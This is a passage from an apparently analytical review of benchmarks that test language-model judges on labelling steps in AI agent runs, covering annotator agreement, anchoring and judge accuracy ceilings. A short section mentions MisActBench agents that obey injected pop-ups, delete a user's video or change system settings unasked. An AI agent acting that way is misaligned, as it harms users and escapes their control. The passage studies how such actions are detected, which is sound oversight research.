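$$\text{macro-}F1 = \frac{1 + \kappa}{2}$$

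A kappa of 0.847 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 92%, close to the published 91.6%. Estimated raw agreement is higher for feasibility than for progress, but feasibility has the lowest kappa because its labels are more skewed.

### Lower agreement on a more open question

Qi and colleagues took 50 failed runs (1,373 steps) from two earlier collections and had three computer science undergraduates, who had trained on other runs, mark every step that contained an error. For each error, the students had to cite specific evidence, such as a task constraint the step violated or an earlier observation it contradicted. Vague reasons such as "the agent seems off-track" did not count. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.538.

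The final set of errors included only the 381 steps that all three students had marked. If the kappa covers all 1,373 steps, these numbers imply that any two students agreed on about 77% or 78% of steps, and that the three were split on about a third of them, or some 450 to 475 steps, which is more than they all marked as errors. Since disputed steps counted as correct, a judge scored against such labels would look overcautious even if many of the extra steps it flagged were errors.

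Agreement also falls as the question becomes more interpretive, even on the same runs. For a separate benchmark, Qi and colleagues had three annotators examine each of 400 failed customer-service runs and pick the earliest step responsible for the failure. Their kappa on that step was 0.91 (91.2% raw agreement). It was 0.73 (84.0%) on whether the error arose in planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification, and 0.41 (68.9%) on whether the step conflicted with the task, with the earlier history or with itself. On coding runs, the kappa for the responsible step was 0.67, even after excluding the 24 of 110 runs on which no two annotators chose the same step.

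The 0.91 is hard to compare with the students' 0.538 because annotators on the customer-service runs had to find one step instead of judging all of them. They also had the official requirements that the run had failed to meet and suggestions from three models. So people do agree poorly about steps, as is commonly believed, when they look for errors of any kind in failed runs, but not when they answer narrower questions with more support.

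### What raises the high figures

The choice of runs probably accounts for some of the gap. The students labelled only failed runs, whereas 472 of the 1,000 runs in *AgentProcessBench* succeeded. Successful runs consist mostly of plainly correct steps, and two people will rarely disagree about those. Fan and colleagues do not report agreement separately for successful and failed runs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

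*MisActBench* has unusually clear cases by design, because most of its misaligned actions come from successful attacks or inserted detours. An action that obeys a pop-up or deletes the user's video is easier to tell from ordinary work than a slightly redundant search is. Ning and colleagues also removed uninformative steps, but it is less clear that this raised agreement. Their guidelines class waiting and clicking on empty areas as aligned, so annotators might have agreed on those steps easily.

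Narrow rules also help annotators agree. Under the error-propagation rule in *AgentProcessBench*, two annotators who agree on where a mistake begins and that the agent never recovers from it will also agree on every later step that depends on it, without judging each one individually. Qi and colleagues describe no such rule for the students, who had to find separate evidence against each step.

*OSWorld-Pro* makes the first question easier by allowing a step to target only the current or the next subgoal. An average task has 9.2 subgoals, and agents never attempt 23.1% of all subgoals, so a typical run covers about seven in 55 steps. If the agent goes through them in order, it changes subgoal six times, so an annotator who repeated the previous step's correct label would be right about nine times in ten. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because its correction for chance uses only the overall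 frequency of each label, not the order of the labels.

Agreement on targets was still very high, with a kappa of 0.987. The two annotators differed on about 1% of steps, or less than one step in a run of average length, so they must have placed nearly every change of subgoal at the same step. The defaults that follow an "infeasible" label also raise agreement on the later questions.

A more serious concern is that the published kappas may use labels that annotators corrected after feedback. When a reviewer disagrees with the annotator on more than 5% of a task's steps, the task goes back to the annotator. Kappas computed from the corrected labels would partly measure how well annotators follow feedback. Wang and colleagues state that the reviewer's labels come from the blind first pass, but they do not state whether the annotator's labels predate the feedback. They describe the result as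 a measure of how much two independent annotators would agree, which only makes sense if the annotator's labels do predate it.

The estimates in the table imply that the annotator and the reviewer differed on about 6% of steps over progress alone. The average disagreement would have to be below 5% if annotators had already revised every task until it came within 5% of the reviewer's blind labels, so the comparison probably includes at least some first-pass labels. This is not conclusive, because the reviewer applies the 5% limit after seeing the annotator's work and may by then have accepted some labels that differ from the blind ones.

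Even if all the labels predate the feedback, the two people already know something of each other's habits. The project had 25 annotators and reviewers and 305 tasks, so with two people per task, each person worked on about 24 tasks on average. An annotator who has received detailed comments on the first ten tasks will probably apply the rules to the eleventh much as the reviewer does. Such feedback is a good way to make labels consistent, but a new pair of people with only the written guidelines would probably agree less.

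### Why annotators differ

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and sometimes because a step has no single obvious label. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) present a statistical model that separates several sources of variation in human labels, including item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise. They found evidence of each in a natural language inference dataset, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The distinction matters for agent steps because adding annotators can average out momentary lapses but can't remove the ambiguity in a step.

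Annotators differ partly because most tasks can be done in several acceptable ways. To add up a column of figures, an agent might type a formula, use a toolbar button or write a short script. An annotator who would have typed the formula may see the script as a detour, while another may see it as normal work. *MisActBench* avoids most such disputes by favouring "aligned" in doubtful cases.

*AgentProcessBench* instead assigns 0 to a step whose outcome is ambiguous, neither clearly helpful nor clearly harmful. The label therefore depends partly on the annotator's confidence, because an annotator who is unsure will tend to choose 0, while a more confident colleague who sees the same facts chooses +1 or −1.

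Annotators also disagree about steps whose value becomes clear only later, as is the case with many neutral ones. Evidence from Qi and colleagues suggests that this happens even when annotators can read the whole run. They had the same three students decide what became of 331 errors that had not been the main cause of failure. An error could be repaired, persist to the end, or lie dormant because nothing later relied on it, as when an agent counts four search results as two and never uses the count. Fleiss' kappa was 0.378, lower than for identifying the errors. Reading ahead gives annotators more evidence, but it also requires them to trace which later steps depend on which earlier ones.

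Qi and colleagues write that they kept a label only if all three students agreed, yet the counts for the three outcomes add up to all 331 errors. The students' kappa was 0.378, so they cannot have agreed on every error. Someone must have settled the disagreements in another way, which the published account does not explain.

The start of an error is also often unclear. In one airline run from the same study, a customer with a $200 budget asks whether the agent can upgrade only the outbound flight to business class. The airline requires every flight in a reservation to have the same cabin class. At step 25 the agent offers the upgrade anyway, and at step 27 it sends the impossible change to the booking system. The annotators chose step 25, where the agent commits to the plan. Someone who thinks of an error as a wrong action could reasonably choose step 27. The agent had also made a separate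 mistake at step 13, when it left a non-refundable $30 insurance fee out of its calculations.

*SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures in long web searches, has an explicit rule for choosing which step to blame. When bad evidence first appears in a tool's result, annotators blame the step that issued the call if the call itself was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the result. They also mark a span of steps around the critical one, and any answer within that span counts as right. This is sensible because the choice of exact step can be arbitrary. However, only one annotator labelled each case, so there is no agreement figure to show how well the rule works.

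Annotators may also not know the environment well. *OSWorld-Pro* covers 31 applications and 19 Linux distributions, and few people know them all. Someone who does not know a program may mistake a hidden menu option for a missing one and label the subgoal infeasible. Wang and colleagues trained annotators in Linux, tested them, and reserved tasks that involved coding for people with a technical background.

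Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in pilot studies. Complex tasks, such as the research questions in GAIA and the customer-service conversations in τ²-Bench, were more mentally demanding for annotators and made them less consistent. Fan and colleagues therefore gave annotators official solutions, along with labels from three language models. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, forbade the students to fill in unstated steps from their own knowledge of the task. This rule makes annotators more consistent with one another, but an expert may have to ignore something true to follow it.

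In *MisActBench*, most disagreements between annotators came from different views of how severe the harm was. If an agent changes a system setting without being asked, one annotator may call this harmful and another irrelevant. Both labels count as misaligned, so some of these disagreements would disappear if the only labels were aligned and misaligned. Others would remain, because an annotator who sees no real harm may also decide that the action plausibly served the task.

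Fatigue is probably a factor in the longest tasks, since an annotator could spend up to 20 hours on one in *OSWorld-Pro*. If annotators and reviewers shared the project's total working time equally, each spent about eight hours on an average task, or around nine minutes per step. Reviewers who only read an annotator's work were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback because the tasks were so long, so Wang and colleagues made them label every task themselves first. Wang and colleagues did not measure fatigue directly. Comparing agreement on early and late steps would be a simple start, although late steps may also be harder for other reasons.

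### Whether model suggestions influenced the labels

Fan and colleagues gave their annotators suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the annotators to verify every step themselves and to treat the suggestions only as guidance. Still, people tend to move toward a suggested answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Both annotators saw the same suggestions, so anchoring could raise their agreement without making their labels more accurate. It could also bring the reference labels closer to the answers of language models, which the benchmark tests.

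Fan and colleagues tested whether the models' suggested labels had biased the annotators by having a separate group label 100 randomly chosen trajectories without seeing them. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps, compared with 89.1% agreement between the two annotators in the main study. They conclude that the suggestions more likely made the work easier than introduced substantial bias. They also cite, as evidence of the annotators' independence, that the final labels agree with the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps.

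The two percentages measure different things, however. The 89.1% is the agreement between two individuals before any discussion, while the 84.06% is the agreement between the new annotations and the "original labels", presumably the ones settled after discussion. Settled labels should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt, so a new annotator of equal skill should match them at least as often as two individuals match each other. The real shortfall may therefore be larger than five percentage points.

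Sampling error alone probably does not explain the shortfall. A hundred trajectories contain about 850 steps, and with the intracluster correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the 95% interval around 84.06% runs from about 81% to 87%. Anchoring is one possible explanation, but the new annotators may instead have made more mistakes because they had less help, which is roughly how Fan and colleagues read the result. As different people, they may also have learned slightly different habits. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the group and the amount of help at the same time.

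The low match with the three models rules out the possibility that annotators simply copied the suggestions, but an annotator can follow a suggestion in doubtful cases and still reject it in many others. A better test would measure how closely the new labels and the original labels each match the three models on the same 100 trajectories. If the original labels were clearly closer, the suggestions must have swayed the annotators, unless they also helped annotators find the right answer. A cleaner experiment would assign new annotators at random to work with or without the suggestions.

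The benchmark's results are some indirect evidence against a strong effect. If the suggestions had heavily shaped the reference labels, the models that supplied them should have an advantage as judges. Averaged over the four task sets, step accuracy is 71.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 70.1% for GPT-5.2, but 78.3% for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, whose labels the annotators never saw. Gemini may simply be the better judge, so a smaller effect remains possible. The conclusion that there was no large bias is plausible, but a shift in a few percent of the labels would be hard to detect and could change the order of judges that score within a point or two of each other.

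Other projects also show annotators the output of models. Qi and colleagues provided suggestions from three models for their customer-service runs, and the final choice of step matched those models in 53.2%, 64.5% and 76.8% of cases. They point out that no single model consistently determined the labels, which again rules out copying, though the suggestions may still have influenced the annotators. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, two annotators reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but these are hard to interpret because both were reviewing the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. *OSWorld-Pro* has the strongest protection against model influence, since its annotators were not allowed to use language models and the organisers checked for violations by looking at repeated patterns and working times. Its high kappas therefore show that people can agree closely on steps without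 a model's help.

### The ceiling on a judge's score

If human labels contain mistakes, even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with them. A simple model gives an idea of how often. Suppose that the label is binary, that two annotators are each right with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

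With $A = 0.891$, each annotator is right about 94.2% of the time. A perfect judge would match an annotator only when the annotator is right, which is on about 94% of steps. This calculation assumes two labels, but *AgentProcessBench* has three, so two annotators who are both wrong may choose different labels. If mistakes fall evenly on the two wrong labels, each annotator's accuracy is 94.3%, so the two-label calculation is close enough.

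A second person who is right 94.2% of the time would match the annotator on only 89.1% of steps. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than people do can therefore agree with an annotator more often than another annotator does.

Judges on this benchmark, however, are scored against labels that two annotators settled by discussion, not against one annotator's labels. In the binary model, both annotators are right on 88.8% of steps and both wrong on 0.3%. They disagree on the other 10.9%, where the reference label is right only if their discussion reaches the right answer. A perfect judge would match the reference on 94.2% of steps if discussion reached the right answer half the time, 97.5% if it did so four times out of five, and 99.7% if it always did. On *MisActBench*, where a majority of three annotators decides the label, a perfect judge would match the reference about 99% of the time under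 the same assumptions.

All this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, but several causes described above produce shared mistakes. Two annotators may both accept the same wrong suggestion from a model, or both lack the same fact about a program. Suppose that this happens on 5% of steps and that they make independent mistakes on the rest. To reach the published 89.1% agreement, they need to agree on 88.5% of the remaining steps, which means that each is right on about 94% of those and on only 89% of all steps. A perfect judge would then match one annotator 89% of the time instead of 94%. Discussion would not fix the shared mistakes, because the annotators would not notice them. Even if they resolved every disagreement correctly, a perfect judge would match the settled labels on no more than about 95% of steps.

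The 94% is close to the highest accuracy possible. When two annotators disagree, at most one of them can be right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed $(1 + A)/2$, or about 94.5% here, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Shared mistakes can only lower it, and agreement figures alone don't determine by how much.

A judge may also share the annotators' mistakes, and it can then score higher than a perfect judge would. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a classifier's agreement with a reference is a lower bound on its true accuracy if, on items where the reference is wrong, the classifier is more likely to be right than to give the same wrong answer. Judges may well violate this condition when annotators worked from the suggestions of similar models.

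Comparisons between judges and people outside the three benchmarks show a similar pattern. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), Richie and colleagues found that models could reach an F1 of 67% on highly uncertain labels where humans reached 57%, so low human agreement does not by itself limit a model's score. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6 Sol decided which of 17 types of error occurred in each agent run. On the 347 decisions that passed a check for common evidence, the two people agreed with each other 85.0% of the time, and the model agreed with them 86.7% of the time on average. If all mistakes were independent, the model would be right about 94% of the time and each person about 92%. But the gap is small, the sample is modest, and the model's lead may come from mistakes it shares with one or both people. The decisions also concern whole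 runs, so they are only a rough guide to agreement on single steps.

Annotators may also agree much less on a particular label than they do on average. Going by the published shares, about 5% of the steps in *AgentProcessBench* are neutral. If each annotator had marked 5% of steps as neutral but never the same ones, they would have disagreed on about 10% of steps from this alone, which is within the 10.9% that Fan and colleagues observed. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but they do not report agreement for each label, and an overall figure of 89.1% is consistent with annotators agreeing on most neutral steps or on hardly any.

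## Judges against human labels on tool-use trajectories

The best judge that Fan and colleagues tested on *AgentProcessBench*, Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with reasoning switched on, matched the settled human labels on 81.6% of steps. A judge that never erred would match them on about 94% or more, if the annotators' mistakes are mostly independent. In 65.8% of runs, the Gemini judge correctly identified the first error or found that there was none. A judge can score fairly well on step accuracy by approving every step, because humans labelled most steps as correct.

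### The AgentProcessBench experiment

The runs come from 200 tasks, 50 each from GAIA, BFCL, τ²-Bench and HotpotQA. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In BFCL and τ²-Bench, the agent interacts with a user over several turns. Five models attempted every task: Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. This produced 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps.

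Fan and colleagues gave 20 judges the same prompt, which included the whole trajectory, the tool definitions and the labelling rules. Each judge had to analyse the steps one by one before listing its labels. Three of the judges had each produced a fifth of the runs, so they were partly rating their own work. There are no separate scores for those runs.

The table shows five of the judges, from best to worst. The last row is a judge that labels every step as correct. Its scores are estimates from the published label shares.

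| Judge | Step accuracy, all steps | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, reasoning | 81.6% | 75.8% | 79.7% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 80.4% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 61.8% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 60.4% | 39.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% | 40.7% |
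| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 35.3% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| Always "correct" | about 63% | about 53% | about 38% | about 77% | about 66% | 20% to 47% |

### How much better than approving everything

Fan and colleagues don't report the baseline in the last row, but it follows from their statistics. On BFCL, for example, the 148 failed runs averaged 9.6 steps, 64.3% of them correct, and the 102 successful runs averaged 11.5 steps, 91.8% of them correct. That makes roughly 1,990 correct steps out of 2,590, or 77%. The same calculation over all four sets gives about 63%.

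Eight of the 20 judges have lower overall step accuracy than this baseline, and a ninth roughly matches it. On BFCL, 17 of the 20 do worse than the baseline, including every version of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini without reasoning beats it by less than a point.

Those 17 judges could still be useful, because step accuracy counts a false alarm the same as a missed error. About 19% of BFCL steps are wrong. A judge that caught every one of them but also marked 30% of the correct steps as wrong would have a step accuracy of around 76%, lower than the 81% for a judge that marked every step as correct.

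The best judge's margin over the baseline also varies a lot between sets, from only 5 points on BFCL to 17 on τ²-Bench and 23 on HotpotQA. On GAIA most steps are wrong, so the better trivial strategy is to reject everything, which would score about 52%. Gemini beats that by 27 points. Most of the evidence that Gemini can tell good steps from bad ones therefore comes from sets other than BFCL.

On first-error accuracy, a judge that approves every step is scored correct on each run that contains no wrong step. The share of such runs isn't published, but the low number of wrong steps in the successful runs implies that it is at least 20%. If every failed run contains at least one wrong step, the share is at most 47.2%, because 472 of the 1,000 runs succeeded. Ten of the eleven open-source judges scored between 37.5% and 46.0%, so it is unclear whether any of them locates first errors better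 than a judge that approves every step.

### An estimate of kappa, and a comparison with people

Fan and colleagues give no kappa for the judges either. If chance agreement between the best judge and the reference labels is 0.532, the level implied by the human annotators' figures, then

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.816 - 0.532}{1 - 0.532} \approx 0.61$$

A second estimate gives a kappa of 0.63, assuming that the judge uses each label as often as the humans did (about 63% of steps correct, 32% wrong and 5% neutral). So the best judge's kappa is probably around 0.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's around 0.4, though the judges' actual label frequencies could shift both estimates.

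The original annotators matched the settled labels on about 94.5% of steps on average, assuming discussion always ended with one of their two labels, but they had an advantage over any judge because they made those labels. The trained newcomers who relabelled 100 trajectories without model suggestions are a fairer comparison, at 84.06%, give or take about three points. The best judge may therefore be no worse than these newcomers, though the comparison is rough because they labelled only a tenth of the trajectories.

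### The effects of size and reasoning

Bigger judges usually did better. In the LLaMA family, step accuracy rose from 35.3% with 3 billion parameters to 52.3% with 8 billion and 54.4% with 70 billion. The 70-billion model gained only 2.1 points over the 8-billion one despite being almost nine times as large, and it scored lower on τ²-Bench (56.9% against 61.1%).

A model's release date can matter more than its size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release than Qwen3-8B with half the parameters, scored higher on both step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Within the later release, going from 4 to 30 billion parameters raised step accuracy from 58.9% to 65.0% but left first-error accuracy at about 44%.

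The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate, because eight of the models come in versions with and without it.

| Judge | Step accuracy, without → with reasoning | First-error accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% → 81.6% | 55.0% → 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 71.4% → 75.9% | 56.8% → 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% → 72.8% | 55.2% → 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% → 71.0% | 58.3% → 57.5% |
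| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 65.0% → 68.5% | 43.9% → 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% → 63.2% | 40.7% → 46.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 58.9% → 60.0% | 44.4% → 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% → 58.8% | 38.9% → 44.1% |

Extra reasoning raised overall step accuracy in all eight pairs and first-error accuracy in six. The prompt required every judge to write out an analysis before answering, so even the judges in the table without extra reasoning did some. A judge that had to answer immediately might do considerably worse.

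Reasoning made some judges less accurate on some benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On HotpotQA, where runs are short, it lowered the step accuracy of Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek by between 0.9 and 4 points. GPT-5.2 had the largest loss, on BFCL, where its step accuracy fell from 71.6% to 64.9% and its first-error accuracy from 52.8% to 44.4%. Fan and colleagues compare the reasoning version with GPT-5.2-Chat, which beat it on both BFCL and τ²-Bench, and suggest that chat models are better tuned to dialogue. That can't fully explain the result, since the plain GPT-5.2 also beat the reasoning version on BFCL.

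Another possibility is that reasoning made GPT-5.2 stricter, which would help on sets where errors are common and hurt where they are rare. Reasoning did raise its score by 4.6 points on GAIA, the set with the most wrong steps, and lower it by 6.7 on BFCL, the set with the fewest. The 4.9-point gain on τ²-Bench fits this explanation less well, because two-thirds of the steps there are correct.

### Why the first error is harder to find

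Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes a series of later ones, and that the later mistakes are easier to recognise than to trace to their source.

Finding the first error is also difficult because a judge must catch it without raising a false alarm on any earlier step. Suppose a judge assesses each step correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will correctly place a first error at step 5 only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$) and get through a faultless ten-step run without a false alarm only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Real judges do better than this because their mistakes cluster in difficult runs, but the task should still get harder as runs get longer.

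The best judge's results fit that prediction.

| Task set | Average steps per run | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 5.4 |
| GAIA | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 14.5 |
| BFCL | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 17.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 19.8 |

As runs get longer, step accuracy rises and first-error accuracy falls. The four sets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only cause.

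Step accuracy and first-error accuracy have a correlation of 0.90 across the 20 judges, but much of that correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Gemini without reasoning ranked second on step accuracy but last among the nine API-based judges on first-error accuracy, largely because it found the right first error in only 40.8% of BFCL runs. Step accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a judge for debugging.

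Some weak judges show the opposite pattern. LLaMA-3.3-70B had a step accuracy of 46.3% on HotpotQA but a first-error accuracy of 60.0%, probably because it labelled many correct steps neutral. Confusing +1 with 0 lowers step accuracy but does not change the position of the first −1.

### Training on the labels, and newer judges

Fan and colleagues also trained a judge on the human labels for 800 trajectories. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same input and training favours those that score above the group's average. They scored each answer by its step accuracy. On the other 200 trajectories, the judge's step accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

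The gain is large, but the model initially scored lower than a judge that approves everything would. If the 200 trajectories have a typical mix of labels, the model could have gained about 7 of the 19 points just by learning to output "correct" more often. The other 12 or so must come from something else, such as better recognition of errors or familiarity with the benchmark's conventions.

Each task also appears in five trajectories. Fan and colleagues do not say whether they kept all five together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If they divided the trajectories at random, the judge was trained on other attempts at nearly all the test tasks, and the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

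A judge can also be trained without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a model reason about a run, label each step and predict whether the run succeeded. Training rewards the model only for predicting the outcome correctly. The idea is that a model that checks the steps properly will predict the outcome correctly more often, so training should also improve the checking. The paper reports first-error accuracy for three small judges on *AgentProcessBench*.

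| Judge | Before training | After training | Untrained score in the original benchmark paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 42.5% | 45.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 43.7% | 49.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 41.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

Only the middle judge clearly improved on the scores in the original paper. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 4.5 points lower in the new paper than in the original, the same amount it gained from training. Differences in prompts or sampling may explain the drop. Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from the effect of a change in set-up.

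The same method did far better on mathematics. It raised the F1 score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, where a judge looks for the first wrong step in a written solution. Fan, Cong and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the step labels leave the outcome uncertain, because this weakens their theoretical bound on how much a model's reasoning must reveal about the steps. A wrong step in mathematics usually means a wrong answer, but in *AgentProcessBench*, 12.4% of the steps in successful GAIA runs were wrong. A model can therefore predict success correctly without having noticed every mistake.

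These small models appear to be the most recent with scores on *AgentProcessBench*. The 20 original judges date from early 2026 or before, so the strongest current models would probably score above 81.6%. The closest evidence on newer judges comes from *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, which applies almost the same three labels to different runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human step labels most often, followed by GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse. This ranking supports the view that small models still lag behind on this task, but GPT-5.5's score cannot be compared directly with Gemini's because the runs differ.

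### ToolPRMBench: choosing between two actions

A judge can also rate steps by comparing them. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) show the judge the history of a run up to some point, the available tools and two possible next actions, and ask which action is correct. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The task suits search methods, in which an agent proposes several actions and a judge picks one. The judge also doesn't have to decide whether a step is neutral or harmful, only which of the two is better.

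The benchmark has nearly 1,000 such pairs, drawn from four collections of tool-use tasks: GTA, ToolTalk, BFCL and ToolSandbox. Li and colleagues built the pairs in two ways:

- In offline sampling, they follow a known correct run up to a certain step and ask a model for its next action. If the action differs in substance from the one in the correct run, the two form a pair.
- In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and they keep only the failures. A language model with access to a correct solution then finds the first wrong step and writes a better action to replace it.

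Either method can produce a bad pair. A different action may be just as good as the one in the correct run, and the model that looks for the first error may pick the wrong step. So Li and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the supposedly correct action was strictly better. They kept pairs with three votes in favour, dropped those with three against, and had people check some of the divided cases. In a random sample of 100 checked pairs, human judgements agreed with the result 96% of the time (95% interval roughly 90% to 98%). The human labels cover only this sample and the divided cases that people checked.

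| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained) | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 86.7% | 40.8% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% | 80.1% | 35.2% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |

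ToolPRM-GRPO is a Qwen3-4B model that Li and colleagues trained on pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox, keeping all pairs from the same instruction on one side of the split. It has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. On the other three collections it averages 76%, while the three commercial models average 84% or 85%.

On BFCL, 13 of the 14 judges that Li and colleagues did not train themselves scored below 50%. One judge could fall below chance by bad luck, but 13 of 14 suggests that the "incorrect" actions in these pairs look better than the "correct" ones. Sometimes the reason is understandable. In one pair, a user wants some files copied into another folder. The rejected action copies them directly by giving their paths, but this tool's copy command works only within the current folder, so the right action is to change folders first. A judge that ignores the tool's description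 would prefer the direct copy.

The checking procedure makes this explanation harder to accept. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both voted on the pairs, yet as judges they picked the "correct" action in fewer than half of the BFCL cases. Either many BFCL pairs passed on divided votes, or the models answer differently when the question already indicates which action is supposed to be better. If the models do answer differently, the votes would be a weak check.

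ToolPRM-GRPO scored 86.4% on BFCL, which shows that the pairs contain something learnable. This could be the rules of the tools or the style of the model that wrote the corrected actions. Style is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the trained judge also beat its untrained base on GTA and ToolTalk, which it hadn't seen in training. Two other versions, trained only to imitate the right answers, scored below the base model on those two collections.

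Li and colleagues also used different models to choose among eight attempts at GTA and BFCL tasks. Models with higher scores on the benchmark improved the agent more, and those scoring below 50% often made it worse. This is good evidence that the comparison measures something useful overall, even if the BFCL pairs need closer examination.

### AgentJudgeBench: ratings of whole call sequences

Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, study how a judge's reliability changes with the difficulty of the task and the information in its prompt. A model reads a request and plans a sequence of tool calls without running any of them. The judge then scores the whole sequence rather than each step. It gives four marks, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls and whether the plan covers the full request.

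The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic tasks from 15 business domains. Each task has a known correct sequence of two to five calls and three versions of the request, from clear to ambiguous. Five models wrote the plans and six judges marked them, once with the correct sequence in the prompt and once without.

A program supplies the reference marks by comparing each plan with the correct sequence. If $p$ is the program's mark and $\ell$ the judge's, alignment is

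$$1 - |p - \ell|$$

averaged over the four marks and all the plans. Human labels serve only as a check on the program. One annotator marked each of 120 hard plans and agreed with the program on 92.7% of marks. Agreement was lowest, at 82.5%, on the structure of the arguments, where the program deducts points for extra but valid arguments that people accept. Since nobody marked a plan twice, there is no figure for agreement between people.

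The ranking of judges depended on whether they were compared with the program or with the human marks. When judges could see the correct sequence, QwQ-32B was closest to the program, but GPT-OSS-120B was closest to the human marks and QwQ-32B was fourth.

Showing judges the correct answer raised the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered that of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9, mostly in the marks for order. Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro follow the answer's order too closely and penalise plans that would work equally well. But the program also deducts points for a different order, so a judge that detects the difference loses alignment only if it deducts too much.

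In a control experiment, Verma and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the answer to an unrelated task. Gemini's alignment was the same as with the real answer, 86.4% on medium requests and 78.9% on hard ones. This too suggests that having any answer made Gemini mark more harshly. The researchers attribute the result to pure anchoring, but a judge that measured a good plan against an unrelated answer would give it almost no marks, and its alignment would collapse. QwQ-32B stayed within 0.2 points of its score without an answer, so it apparently ignored the irrelevant one.

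Without the correct answer, all six judges had alignment between about 77% and 82% on the hardest requests for four of the five planning models. Verma and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that larger judges can't exceed. At least part of it may have a simpler explanation. In the formula, a judge that gives full marks to everything has $\ell = 1$, so its alignment equals $p$, the average mark the program gave the plans. The prompt without the answer told judges to start from full marks, and they gave identical marks 92.6% of the time, against 79.1% with the answer.

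In a test of this account, changing the starting mark to 0.5 raised alignment by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planning models and by at most one point for the other three. The prompt therefore explains part of the result for poor plans. For good plans, the judges may be unable to see what is wrong because an ambiguous request gives them little to check the plan against.

The format of the judge's answer made a larger difference than most other settings. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, using a rubric with a separate mark for each criterion raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form verdict. With a different judge and planning model, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. A rubric is easy to try, but the results from these two pairs of models don't show that it will help with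 hard requests.

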